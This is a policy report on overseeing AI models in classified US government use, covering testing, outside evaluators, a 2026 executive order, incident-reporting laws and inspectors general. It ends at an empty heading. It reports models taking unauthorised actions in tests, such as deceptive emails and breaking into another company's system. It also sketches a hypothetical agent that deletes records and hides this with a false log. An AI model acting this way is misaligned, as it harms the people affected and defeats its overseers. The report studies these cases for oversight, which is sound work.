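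They can also argue that delay does harm. While officials test a new model, analysts use an older one, which may make more mistakes, or read forty reports by hand and miss something. Meanwhile, an adversary with fewer rules may get better tools. Hegseth's strategy states that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The first argument is right that accreditation is not the place to judge a model's behaviour, but the Pentagon then needs somewhere else to do it. This makes the separate testing track more important, and Hegseth's strategy lists testing as a blocker too.

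The argument from delay is stronger for some uses than others. A poor summary of travel rules does little damage, so the Pentagon could reasonably release a new model for that work after a short test. Even a rare error in a model that helps choose targets could kill the wrong people, so a few more weeks of testing may be worthwhile. The strategy's 30-day target does not distinguish between these uses.

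Testing also doesn't have to take long. A computer can run thousands of prompts through a model in hours. Writing good prompts and scoring the answers takes much longer, but the Pentagon could reuse many of the prompts and automate simple checks, such as whether a cited report exists. It could run the old and new models on the same tasks. If the new model cited fewer nonexistent sources, that would be a good reason to install it quickly.

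Such comparisons would show whether delay does more harm than haste. The strategy requires officials to track how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but not how often the models are wrong.

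## Can outside evaluators test a model that is used in secret?

Outside evaluators could test a model on a classified network if the government and the developer let them, but none appears to have published such a test. Evaluators mostly test public models, and their results are a poor guide to a government version with different training, tools and filters. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models. The review covers cyber capabilities before release, not behaviour in classified use, and the government has refused to publish the review's rules.

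### Why results may not carry over

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish a model from a system. The model is the trained network with its weights. The system is what users interact with, including the interface, data, safety filters and setting. One model can underlie many systems with different risks, and a government version can differ from the public one in both its model and its system.

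An evaluator might find that a public model refuses 95 out of 100 requests for help breaking into computer networks. The government version might refuse far fewer because its developer trained it to assist with authorised cyber operations. That extra training could also damage the model's safety training. Hurel and colleagues list such damage among the risks of letting outsiders fine-tune a model, but a developer could also cause it by accident.

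Test results also depend on how the model is set up. The evaluator may have used a plain chat window, while an analyst's copy can search databases and run code. An agency might also use system instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, to tell it to treat every user as authorised. If the evaluator tested the commercial service with its filters on, the result would overstate the protection around Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything.

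A July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why evaluators need to report which safeguards were active. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber-safety classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Because those classifiers were off, the count may be a better guide to a lightly filtered government version than to the public product.

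Tests of a public model are much better evidence of what a government version can do than of what it will refuse to do. If the public model can find a certain kind of software flaw, the government version probably can too, since training a model to refuse less rarely removes its skills.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new frontier model, describing how they tested it and what they found. There is no well-known system card for a government version. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement included no results. Customers may have received more information in private. The same tests could have produced different results for Claude Gov than for Anthropic's other models, because Anthropic had changed when the Claude Gov models refuse.

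### What an evaluator would need

To test a government version properly, an evaluator would need access to the model, staff with clearances, a secure facility, realistic tasks and permission to publish. Each of the main candidates lacks at least one of these or has not said whether it has them all.

| Evaluator | Model access | Clearances and secure facilities | Realistic tasks | Permission to publish |
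|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Yes, for some companies' public models. Government versions: unknown | Available to a federal body, but its own capacity is unclear | Would depend on other agencies | Officials can withdraw it |
| UK AISI | Yes, for leading public models. American government versions: unknown | British clearances do not by themselves open American networks | Would depend on the US government | Yes, for much of its work on public models |
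| US nuclear weapons laboratories | Los Alamos has the weights of o3 | Yes | Yes, in their own fields | Only after a check for classified information |
| Private evaluators | Depends on the developer | Unclear | Mostly invented tasks | Depends on the contract |

On paper, the national laboratories come closest to being outside evaluators. Los Alamos's staff are independent of OpenAI but not of the government, which funds the laboratory. Los Alamos also uses the model itself.

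Private evaluators include Apollo Research and METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks. They usually test a model at the developer's invitation. On a classified network, they would also need the government's invitation.

UK AISI has the strongest public record of testing among the government institutes. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI, part of NIST, has a more relevant mandate because the Trump administration refocused it on national security in 2025. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

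CAISI then lost influence. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for the reports to resume in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

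The pause was either partial or temporary. NIST has since posted notices about CAISI's work on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and about a joint exercise with UK AISI. But CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its findings about content manipulation in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*). These were mostly unclassified tests of models that anyone could use. An evaluator who tested Claude Gov on a secret network would have far less control over what became public.

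### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified way to benchmark models and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmarks measure advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director consults other officials, then decides which models qualify. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

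Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences. The public may get access later than these partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

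Officials finished the framework around 1 August. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" was clearly defined. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies reportedly have to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, which stay in high-security environments that log all access. Even the developer's employees would have limited access during the review.

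None of this tests a model in classified use. The order does not require anyone to examine a government version, the software around it or the work that analysts give it. Its benchmarks cover only hacking skill, so a model could go through the full 30 days and still invent sources in intelligence summaries. The order also tells the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems to prioritise the "cyber defense" of their systems, but this means protecting the systems from attackers, not testing the models. The Pentagon's own tests of new models therefore remain the main known check on how they behave before classified use.

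The NSA is also an awkward choice for an outside evaluator. It decides which models the order covers, but according to news reports it was already using Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models that prompted the order. Its experts may well be the best judges of cyber capability, but they have reasons to want such models for their own work.

#### How voluntary is it?

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme may miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. So far, many critics have instead complained that developers cannot really decline.

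Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the general release had to wait until the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the programme as a de facto licensing regime.

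Anthropic's experience gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licensing. But this pressure concerns public releases, and it gives nobody outside the government a way to test the models agencies run on their own networks.

### What the government has withheld

Officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The group asked for speed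 because new models were already going through the review and the value of the records was "measured in weeks" (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026).

It got nothing for eight weeks, and then a list of what it could not have. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, withheld all 30 records that the government had found, a total of 60 pages. The list, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes, includes:

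- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July, which the government withheld on grounds that include national security;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government says is its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

Officials began clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. Even without the framework's contents, this shows that they were running at least part of the scheme before they had finished writing its rules.

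The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. No court ruling on these claims appears to be public. Outsiders still do not know what threshold a model must meet to be covered, which companies take part, or what happens if the government and a developer disagree.

It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Axios raised this question in August in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Conner (2026) was still asking in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose the findings it publishes about them.

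### Is the secrecy justified?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, calls the framework a rulebook for protecting the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian-led oversight, wants AI governance in an agency where people can see and question it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar shift, with decisions about who may use these models moving out of open politics.

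The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. It describes a hypothetical administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public cannot rule it out while the partner lists stay secret.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees the order as a useful basis for regulation but faults it for not being mandatory, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears a scheme more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's. Publishing the framework would help both critics, since neither can judge its burdens or gaps without the text.

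Semafor defends the administration on two grounds. First, it argues that the process is too new for there to be much to hide. Making flying safe took decades of regulation and scientific progress, and nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. Second, it argues that the review gives the government a head start on new methods of cyber attack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

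The second argument is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. If officials published the test questions, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would mean little. Foreign intelligence services could also learn which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most. But officials could define "covered" without revealing any of this. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face review. The EU already publishes its criteria for classifying AI, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

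The argument that it is too early to publish is weaker, because agencies often publish draft rules and change them after comments. It also does not explain why the government will not state its legal authority. Officials can reasonably keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but they could publish a separate explanation of that authority.

### RUSI's way of matching access to risk

Developers, like governments, restrict testing because they fear that an evaluator could leak a valuable model or let in someone who steals it. Hurel and colleagues tried to identify which risks each kind of access creates. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

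Outside evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator types prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access also provides some inside information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words, or lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

The paper then divides access into more specific kinds and rates how much each would help someone cause particular harms. "High" means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access, "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little.

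| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around its safety controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Reading the weights and other internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing the weights and other internals | Medium | High | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk of theft, because someone could collect many of the model's answers and train a copy on them. Developers can respond by limiting and logging queries. For access to the weights, the paper recommends stronger measures, such as secure hardware from which evaluators cannot export files. It cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, when the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta shared it with approved researchers.

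Outside evaluators could run many of the missing tests on government versions with only black-box access, which lets them query a model without seeing its weights. For example, they could measure how often Claude Gov refuses, lies or invents sources. If the developer did not train the model on classified data, it could host the government version on an unclassified server, where evaluators without clearances could test it with invented documents. The General Services Administration's 2025 agreement to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies suggests that at least some versions can run outside classified networks.

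An unclassified test would still leave out the agency's tools, instructions and filters. A smaller team with security clearances could repeat part of the test on the classified network and check whether the results changed. If they did not, the unclassified results would be a much better guide to how the model behaves in use.

#### Limits of the framework

Hurel and colleagues did not design the framework for classified work. They exclude government regulators and open models, and consider how to protect the developer's secrets but not the government's. On a classified network, an evaluator who never saw the weights could still see an intelligence report in a prompt. An agency would need a second set of ratings for the sensitivity of the tasks and files.

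The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls "indicative", and nobody has yet checked them against real incidents. They also cover only the risks of giving an evaluator access. The paper acknowledges that too little access can leave dangers undiscovered, but it does not rate that risk, so developers who use the matrix alone might be too cautious about granting access.

The paper also concentrates on harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, and says less about what a model might do during a test. This soon looked like a serious omission. Nolan describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access in a cybersecurity test because Irregular, an outside evaluator, had misconfigured the environment. The model then broke into another company's system. An air-gapped network would have kept it off the internet, but other systems on that network could still be exposed, so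 evaluators would need an isolated copy.

### Which findings could be published?

Evaluators could often report how a model performed without revealing what an agency uses it for. For example, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions, giving a count for each model and describing the behaviour. But a count alone can mislead. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, and readers cannot work out a failure rate without knowing how many trials there were.

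Nuclear weapons research offers a precedent involving more sensitive knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons announced that they had built a classifier to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. They reported 96% accuracy in early tests on invented prompts. The classifier was meant for ordinary Claude users, but the same approach could work for a government version.

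Suppose testers give Claude Gov and the public Claude the same 2,000 invented intelligence files to summarise. Claude Gov cites a nonexistent source in 14 summaries and the public model in 9. The testers could publish both numbers, the type of error and the version of each model while revealing almost nothing about real operations to an adversary. Readers would learn that both models make this error in less than 1% of summaries, and that the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

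Narrow test results are riskier to release than broad ones. A pass rate for summarising reports on one country's missile programme would reveal an interest in that programme, and a low score might encourage the country to plant confusing documents. Refusal rates by topic could show which operations a developer had trained the model to support. Evaluators could avoid much of this risk by reporting results in broad categories, such as invented sources, missed facts, ignored instructions and attempts to get around monitoring. Full prompts and answers from real work would have to stay secret.

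Agencies would still have a reason to withhold embarrassing results by calling them sensitive. They could reduce that temptation by agreeing with the evaluator before the test on which figures it will publish, whatever the outcome. If officials later withheld one of those figures, the public would at least know it was missing.

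## Who is told when an AI system fails on a classified network?

No single rule sets who must be told when an AI system fails on a classified network. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some serious incidents, but these laws rarely apply to secret government use. Inside the US government, staff report cyber incidents, improper intelligence work, accidents, civilian deaths and lost records through separate channels. An AI error that involves no intruder, breaks no rule and hurts nobody can fall outside most of these channels. A Senate bill from October 2026 would require large AI contractors to report worrying behaviour by their models, but contractors often cannot see how their models behave on classified networks.

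### What developers must tell states and the EU

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers:

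- death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, alters them or gains access to them without permission;
- death or injury after people lose control of a model;
- a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, for example through an unsupervised cyberattack or help with a biological weapon;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

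The law has no general exemption for models that a government uses. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so most official use falls outside the catastrophe and deception categories. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not depend on that definition. If a model on a classified network escaped its operators' control and someone died, the developer would seem to have a duty to report the incident to California.

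Another clause probably removes much of that duty. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, and contracts for classified work normally forbid the developer from disclosing classified information. The developer could perhaps still report that an incident happened, if that fact was not itself classified. The public would not see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly totals, leaving out anything that would compromise national security.

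New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's categories and its exclusion for lawful federal activity, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act has no clause giving federal contracts precedence, but this makes little difference for classified details, since a state law cannot authorise a company to break federal secrecy rules.

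The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Providers have 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, and 2 after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a separate duty described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

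A failure on an American secret network would not trigger the first duty, because it would not have happened in a member state. A failure in a European system that officials use only for defence or national security would not trigger it either, because the Act excludes such systems. Systems shared by an intelligence service and a police force are harder to classify. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points to the difficulty of separating national security from public security, so the two agencies might disagree about whether to report a failure.

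The reporting duty for general-purpose models could cover failures in classified use, since the military exclusion applies only to systems. A developer that sells the same model in Europe might have to tell the AI Office about a failure it learned of through classified work. No European authority appears to have tested this reading, and American secrecy law would bar the developer from including the details.

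### Channels inside the US government

People who work on classified systems have other places to report problems. The table covers the main ones that could apply to AI.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who is told | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents at defence contractors | Activity over a computer network that harms, or could harm, a system or the information on it | 72 hours for a contractor's unclassified systems, immediately for its classified ones | The Pentagon | Normally nothing |
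| Intelligence oversight | Intelligence work that may break a law, an executive order or official policy, or a lawful matter that is highly sensitive | Quarterly, or immediately if serious or highly sensitive | The Pentagon's senior intelligence oversight official, who reports to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board | Nothing routinely, though requesters have obtained redacted reports under the Freedom of Information Act |
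| Military accidents | Unplanned death, injury, illness or property damage, other than from enemy action | Depends on severity | The chain of command and the service's safety centre | Statistics, and often a separate legal report after an aircraft crash |
| Civilian harm | Reason to think that a US operation killed or injured civilians | Annual report due on 1 May | The military command responsible, then Congress | An unclassified version of the annual report |
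| Lost federal records | Unlawful or accidental destruction or alteration of an agency's records | "Promptly" | The National Archives | The Archives lists cases on its website |

Officials designed these reporting channels for other problems, and none appears to have a category for AI errors. The Intelligence Oversight Board, for example, is a small group of presidential advisers who look for intelligence activities that may be illegal and can alert the president to them. It was not set up to investigate why a model misread a document.

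The contractor rules apply mainly to systems that contractors run. Cloud companies have a similar duty for the services they provide to the Pentagon. If the government runs the network, its security staff decide whether an event counts as an incident. Federal law defines an incident as something that endangers information "without lawful authority", or that violates a law or a security policy. An AI agent, a model that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself, may have full authority to change the files it ruins, so the damage might not meet the first part of that definition.

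### An agent that deletes the wrong reports

Suppose an analyst at a Pentagon intelligence agency asks an AI agent to remove duplicates from a database of 20,000 reports on a foreign missile programme. The agent has permission to edit and delete files. It mistakes 300 separate reports for duplicates and deletes them, then changes the dates on 50 others to make them consistent. No hacker is involved, none of the reports concerns an American, and nobody has broken a law or a policy. A colleague notices the missing reports a month later.

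None of the public duties would apply. Nobody is hurt, and the loss is far too small to be a catastrophe. Even if the agent hid the deletions with a false log entry, California's deception category probably would not cover it, because the model would have deceived the analyst, not its developer. The EU's rule also does not cover the agency's national security work.

#### Cyber incident reports

The contractor rules may cover this case, because they apply to harmful activity over a computer network and do not say that the activity must come from an outsider. If a contractor ran the database, its lawyers could reasonably decide that the deletion harmed "information" and had to be reported. They could also decide that the agent was doing authorised maintenance badly and that no report was required. Most contractors' security teams look for intruders, so they may never consider whether to report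 the deletion.

If the agency ran the database, its staff would have even less reason to file a report. The agent had valid access, so they could conclude that it acted with lawful authority. They might decide otherwise if the analyst had told the agent never to delete anything without approval, because ignoring that instruction might also have violated a security policy.

#### Intelligence oversight reports

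The analyst's request was lawful, so the deletion would not count as a "questionable intelligence activity". Deleting records that a surveillance law required the agency to keep would count, as would searching for information about Americans without authority.

The Pentagon directive also asks for reports on highly sensitive matters that are legal but could damage confidence in intelligence work. The systemic loss of protected information is one example, and 300 missing reports on a missile programme might qualify. But someone at the agency would have to decide that the loss was serious enough to report to the Pentagon's oversight official. An official who saw it as a database fault would probably restore a backup without telling anyone.

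#### Accident and civilian harm reports

Accident investigators deal mainly with injuries and physical damage, so they would be unlikely to investigate lost data. They might investigate if the same agent managed aircraft maintenance records and a plane crashed because the agent had deleted a warning.

The civilian harm channel would apply only if the error contributed to a strike. Suppose one of the deleted reports said that a factory had closed and families had moved in. If an officer later approved an attack on the building, investigators would probably begin with the strike and work backwards. They would find the missing report only if they checked the database's history and knew that an AI agent had edited it.

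#### Lost records

The rules on federal records are the best match. An agency must tell the National Archives when records are destroyed, whether accidentally or deliberately, and the rules also cover unauthorised changes. The agency must describe what it lost, explain the circumstances and say how it will prevent further losses. It might not have to report the loss if the 300 files were only copies and the official versions were safe elsewhere.

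Under the records rules, the agency would therefore report the failure to archivists, who have no particular skill in testing AI. The rules don't require it to tell the model's developer or other agencies that use the same agent. If the agent had invented a source in a summary instead of deleting reports, it would not have destroyed a record. Staff could still report the failure to an inspector general or another watchdog, but no reporting rule in the table would clearly require them to.

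### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want AI contractors to report failures directly to the Pentagon. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, Vincent reports. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue detailed rules.

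Contractors would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour, starting when they discovered that it was material. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who can reach the weights, how they protect their models, and whether those models have evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

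Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand stresses the danger of deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The bill addresses both concerns but sets stricter deadlines for security. A company would have to report stolen weights within three days, but it could spend weeks deciding whether a strange pattern of deletions was material before the seven-day reporting deadline began to run.

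No vote on the bill appears to be public as of early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January, though senators could reintroduce it or add it to a defence act. In November, other lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, along with safeguards for federal AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It is unclear whether the board could examine failures on classified networks.

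In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a milder option as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance for contractors on insider threats, but it would not require anyone to report an incident.

#### Gillibrand's earlier bill

The October bill has a broader predecessor, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). Gillibrand introduced it alone on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It sets the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines and requires developers to report "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action," among other things.

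Deleting 300 original reports might count as unauthorised action, because the analyst allowed the agent to remove only duplicates. The developer could answer that the agent was authorised to delete files and made a mistake. The bill requires the Pentagon to publish examples of reportable incidents, which could settle such cases in advance. It also excludes behaviour that the developer has already disclosed, so a developer could warn at the start that its agents sometimes delete the wrong files and then argue that it need not report each case.

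The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would send reports of AI failures first to the under secretary for research and engineering. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, also chairs the board that removes obstacles to rapid AI deployment, which gives him a strong interest in fast deployment. The bill reduces this problem by requiring the Pentagon to pass the reports on to other offices, including its chief information officer and the NSA's AI security centre, and to notify the armed services committees of Congress within seven days.

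### How can a contractor report what it cannot see?

A contractor without access to classified networks can still report attacks on its own servers, failures in its own tests and strange behaviour among commercial users. If the public version of an agent started deleting the wrong files, the contractor could warn the Pentagon that the government version might do the same, and such warnings alone could justify a reporting law.

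A developer cannot report an error in classified use unless someone tells it. The deadlines in both Senate bills start when the developer discovers a problem, so one with no access to the logs could comply without reporting anything. The Pentagon could mistake the lack of reports for evidence that the model was working well. The October bill's 90-day certification has the same weakness, because a developer can honestly certify that its information is complete as far as it knows.

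In New York, a developer that files a report about a model modified by an unrelated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Pentagon could similarly require contractors to state which deployments they can monitor. If a company reported that it found no incidents on commercial servers and had no access to two classified networks, its report would be much more useful than one stating only that it found no incidents.

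Legislators could also put part of the duty on the government, as Gillibrand's June bill does by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress of incidents it discovers itself. The bill also requires logs and continuous monitoring for the riskiest uses, such as support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations. Our agency's use of an agent on its database of missile reports might not fall into these categories, so the agent could run without the extra logs.

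The bill does not explicitly require the Pentagon to tell the developer what went wrong. An agency could describe the fault in general terms, for example by saying that an agent had deleted files it wrongly identified as duplicates, without revealing that the files concerned missiles. The developer could then try to reproduce the error on invented documents and warn its other customers.

Any duty to report failures might lead companies to investigate less, since they need not report what they have not discovered. A company that reports worrying behaviour by its model gives the Pentagon a reason to cancel its contract, and Anthropic's exclusion has shown suppliers how much business they can lose in a dispute. The Pentagon could encourage openness by promising not to punish companies for prompt reports, while still penalising those that hide failures.

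### A proposal for notice within 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a faster and more demanding regime. Ortega, who worked at Apollo Research, modelled it on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier AI system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might argue that the system cannot help an ordinary technician find and exploit software flaws.

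An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in this case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then help contain the harm, examine the model and the developer's documents, and require every relevant developer to fix similar weaknesses.

The definition is the proposal's main advantage over California's law and the Senate bills. An event can count without causing a death, and there is no need to argue about whether a fault is "material". If the technician did find a serious flaw with the model's help, the claim would be weaker even if nobody used the flaw. Near misses would also count, as they do in aviation.

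As it stands, the proposal would not cover the deleted reports, because Ortega limits it to systems the public can use and to the most extreme threats. An agency could still use the same method on a classified network. Before giving an agent access to the database, it could state in writing that the agent would delete only exact duplicates. Deleting even one other report would then be an incident by definition.

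Agencies would need to choose such claims carefully. If they claimed that a model never made mistakes in summaries, staff would constantly have to file reports. They could instead set an acceptable error rate for routine work and reserve the 24-hour rule for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending orders.

A shorter deadline does not help if nobody notices the failure, and in our example a month passed before anyone did. Ortega's proposal gives the developer most of the responsibility for reporting, but it also suggests that consumers and companies that build on a model may need a way to report. On a classified network, analysts are most likely to see the problem first, so a simple form that sent their reports to a cleared AI team might help more than cutting the developer's deadline from 72 hours to 24.

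### What is known about AI in Venezuela and Iran

The US military used AI in at least one major conflict in 2026, but the public knows very little about how well it worked.

No official account appears to confirm what Claude did in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. The court record confirms that an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's role in a military operation, but the link to Maduro comes from press reports. Claude may have helped plan the raid or only summarised background documents.

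Fox News reports that the US military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. Neither this statement nor the March press report that US forces were using Anthropic's tools there shows whether a model suggested a particular target or how often its answers were wrong. AI errors could still affect decisions made by humans, because an officer might rely on a faulty summary.

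No completed public inquiry appears to have examined AI's part in either operation. In the closest case, a missile struck a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February. Unnamed officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military investigation pointed to an American strike based on outdated target data. Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had helped select the target, and no published finding appears to answer that question.

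The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties in 2026 would normally be due in May 2027. The law requires these reports to give the date, place and type of each operation and the number of casualties, but not the software that staff used. Investigators could correctly attribute a strike to outdated data without knowing whether the officer who approved it got that data from a model. To find out, they would need the model's logs as well as the target file.

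## Can inspectors general and civil liberties offices check classified AI?

Inspectors general have the legal power to check classified AI. They can read nearly any record their agency holds, including logs that a model's developer cannot see. But American watchdogs' main published reviews of government AI cover policy, staffing, contracts and security, and contain little information about how often models are wrong. The watchdogs are also weaker now. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 18 inspectors general and removed most members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Only one of the board's five seats has been filled since then.

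### What inspectors general may see

An inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence community as a whole cover most classified uses of AI. The president appoints all four with the Senate's consent, and only the president can remove them.

By law, the inspector general of the intelligence community has direct access to the records of programmes under review and can question any employee or contractor. High classification alone does not justify refusing access. The other three inspectors general have similar rights. All four can also subpoena documents from companies, and the Pentagon's inspector general can compel people outside the government to testify.

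These powers could fill several gaps in developers' oversight. An inspector general could read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, which Anthropic cannot see. They could also demand a cloud company's logs, or ask OpenAI's cleared engineers whether they had ever seen a request that crossed one of OpenAI's red lines.

An agency's leaders can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told.

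| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry | Grounds | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | The defense secretary | To preserve national security, if the inquiry needs access to operational plans, intelligence or similar material | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| Intelligence community | The director of national intelligence | To protect vital national security interests | The director's reasons within seven days |
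| CIA | The CIA director | The same | The director's reasons within seven days |
| NSA | Officials above the NSA's own director, chiefly the defense secretary | The same | Reasons, sent to the intelligence committees |

These notices give Congress a chance to object, but they can be classified, so the public might never learn that an agency head had stopped an inquiry into an AI system. Few formal blocks are publicly known. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny has easier options, such as handing over records slowly.

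### The dismissals of January 2025

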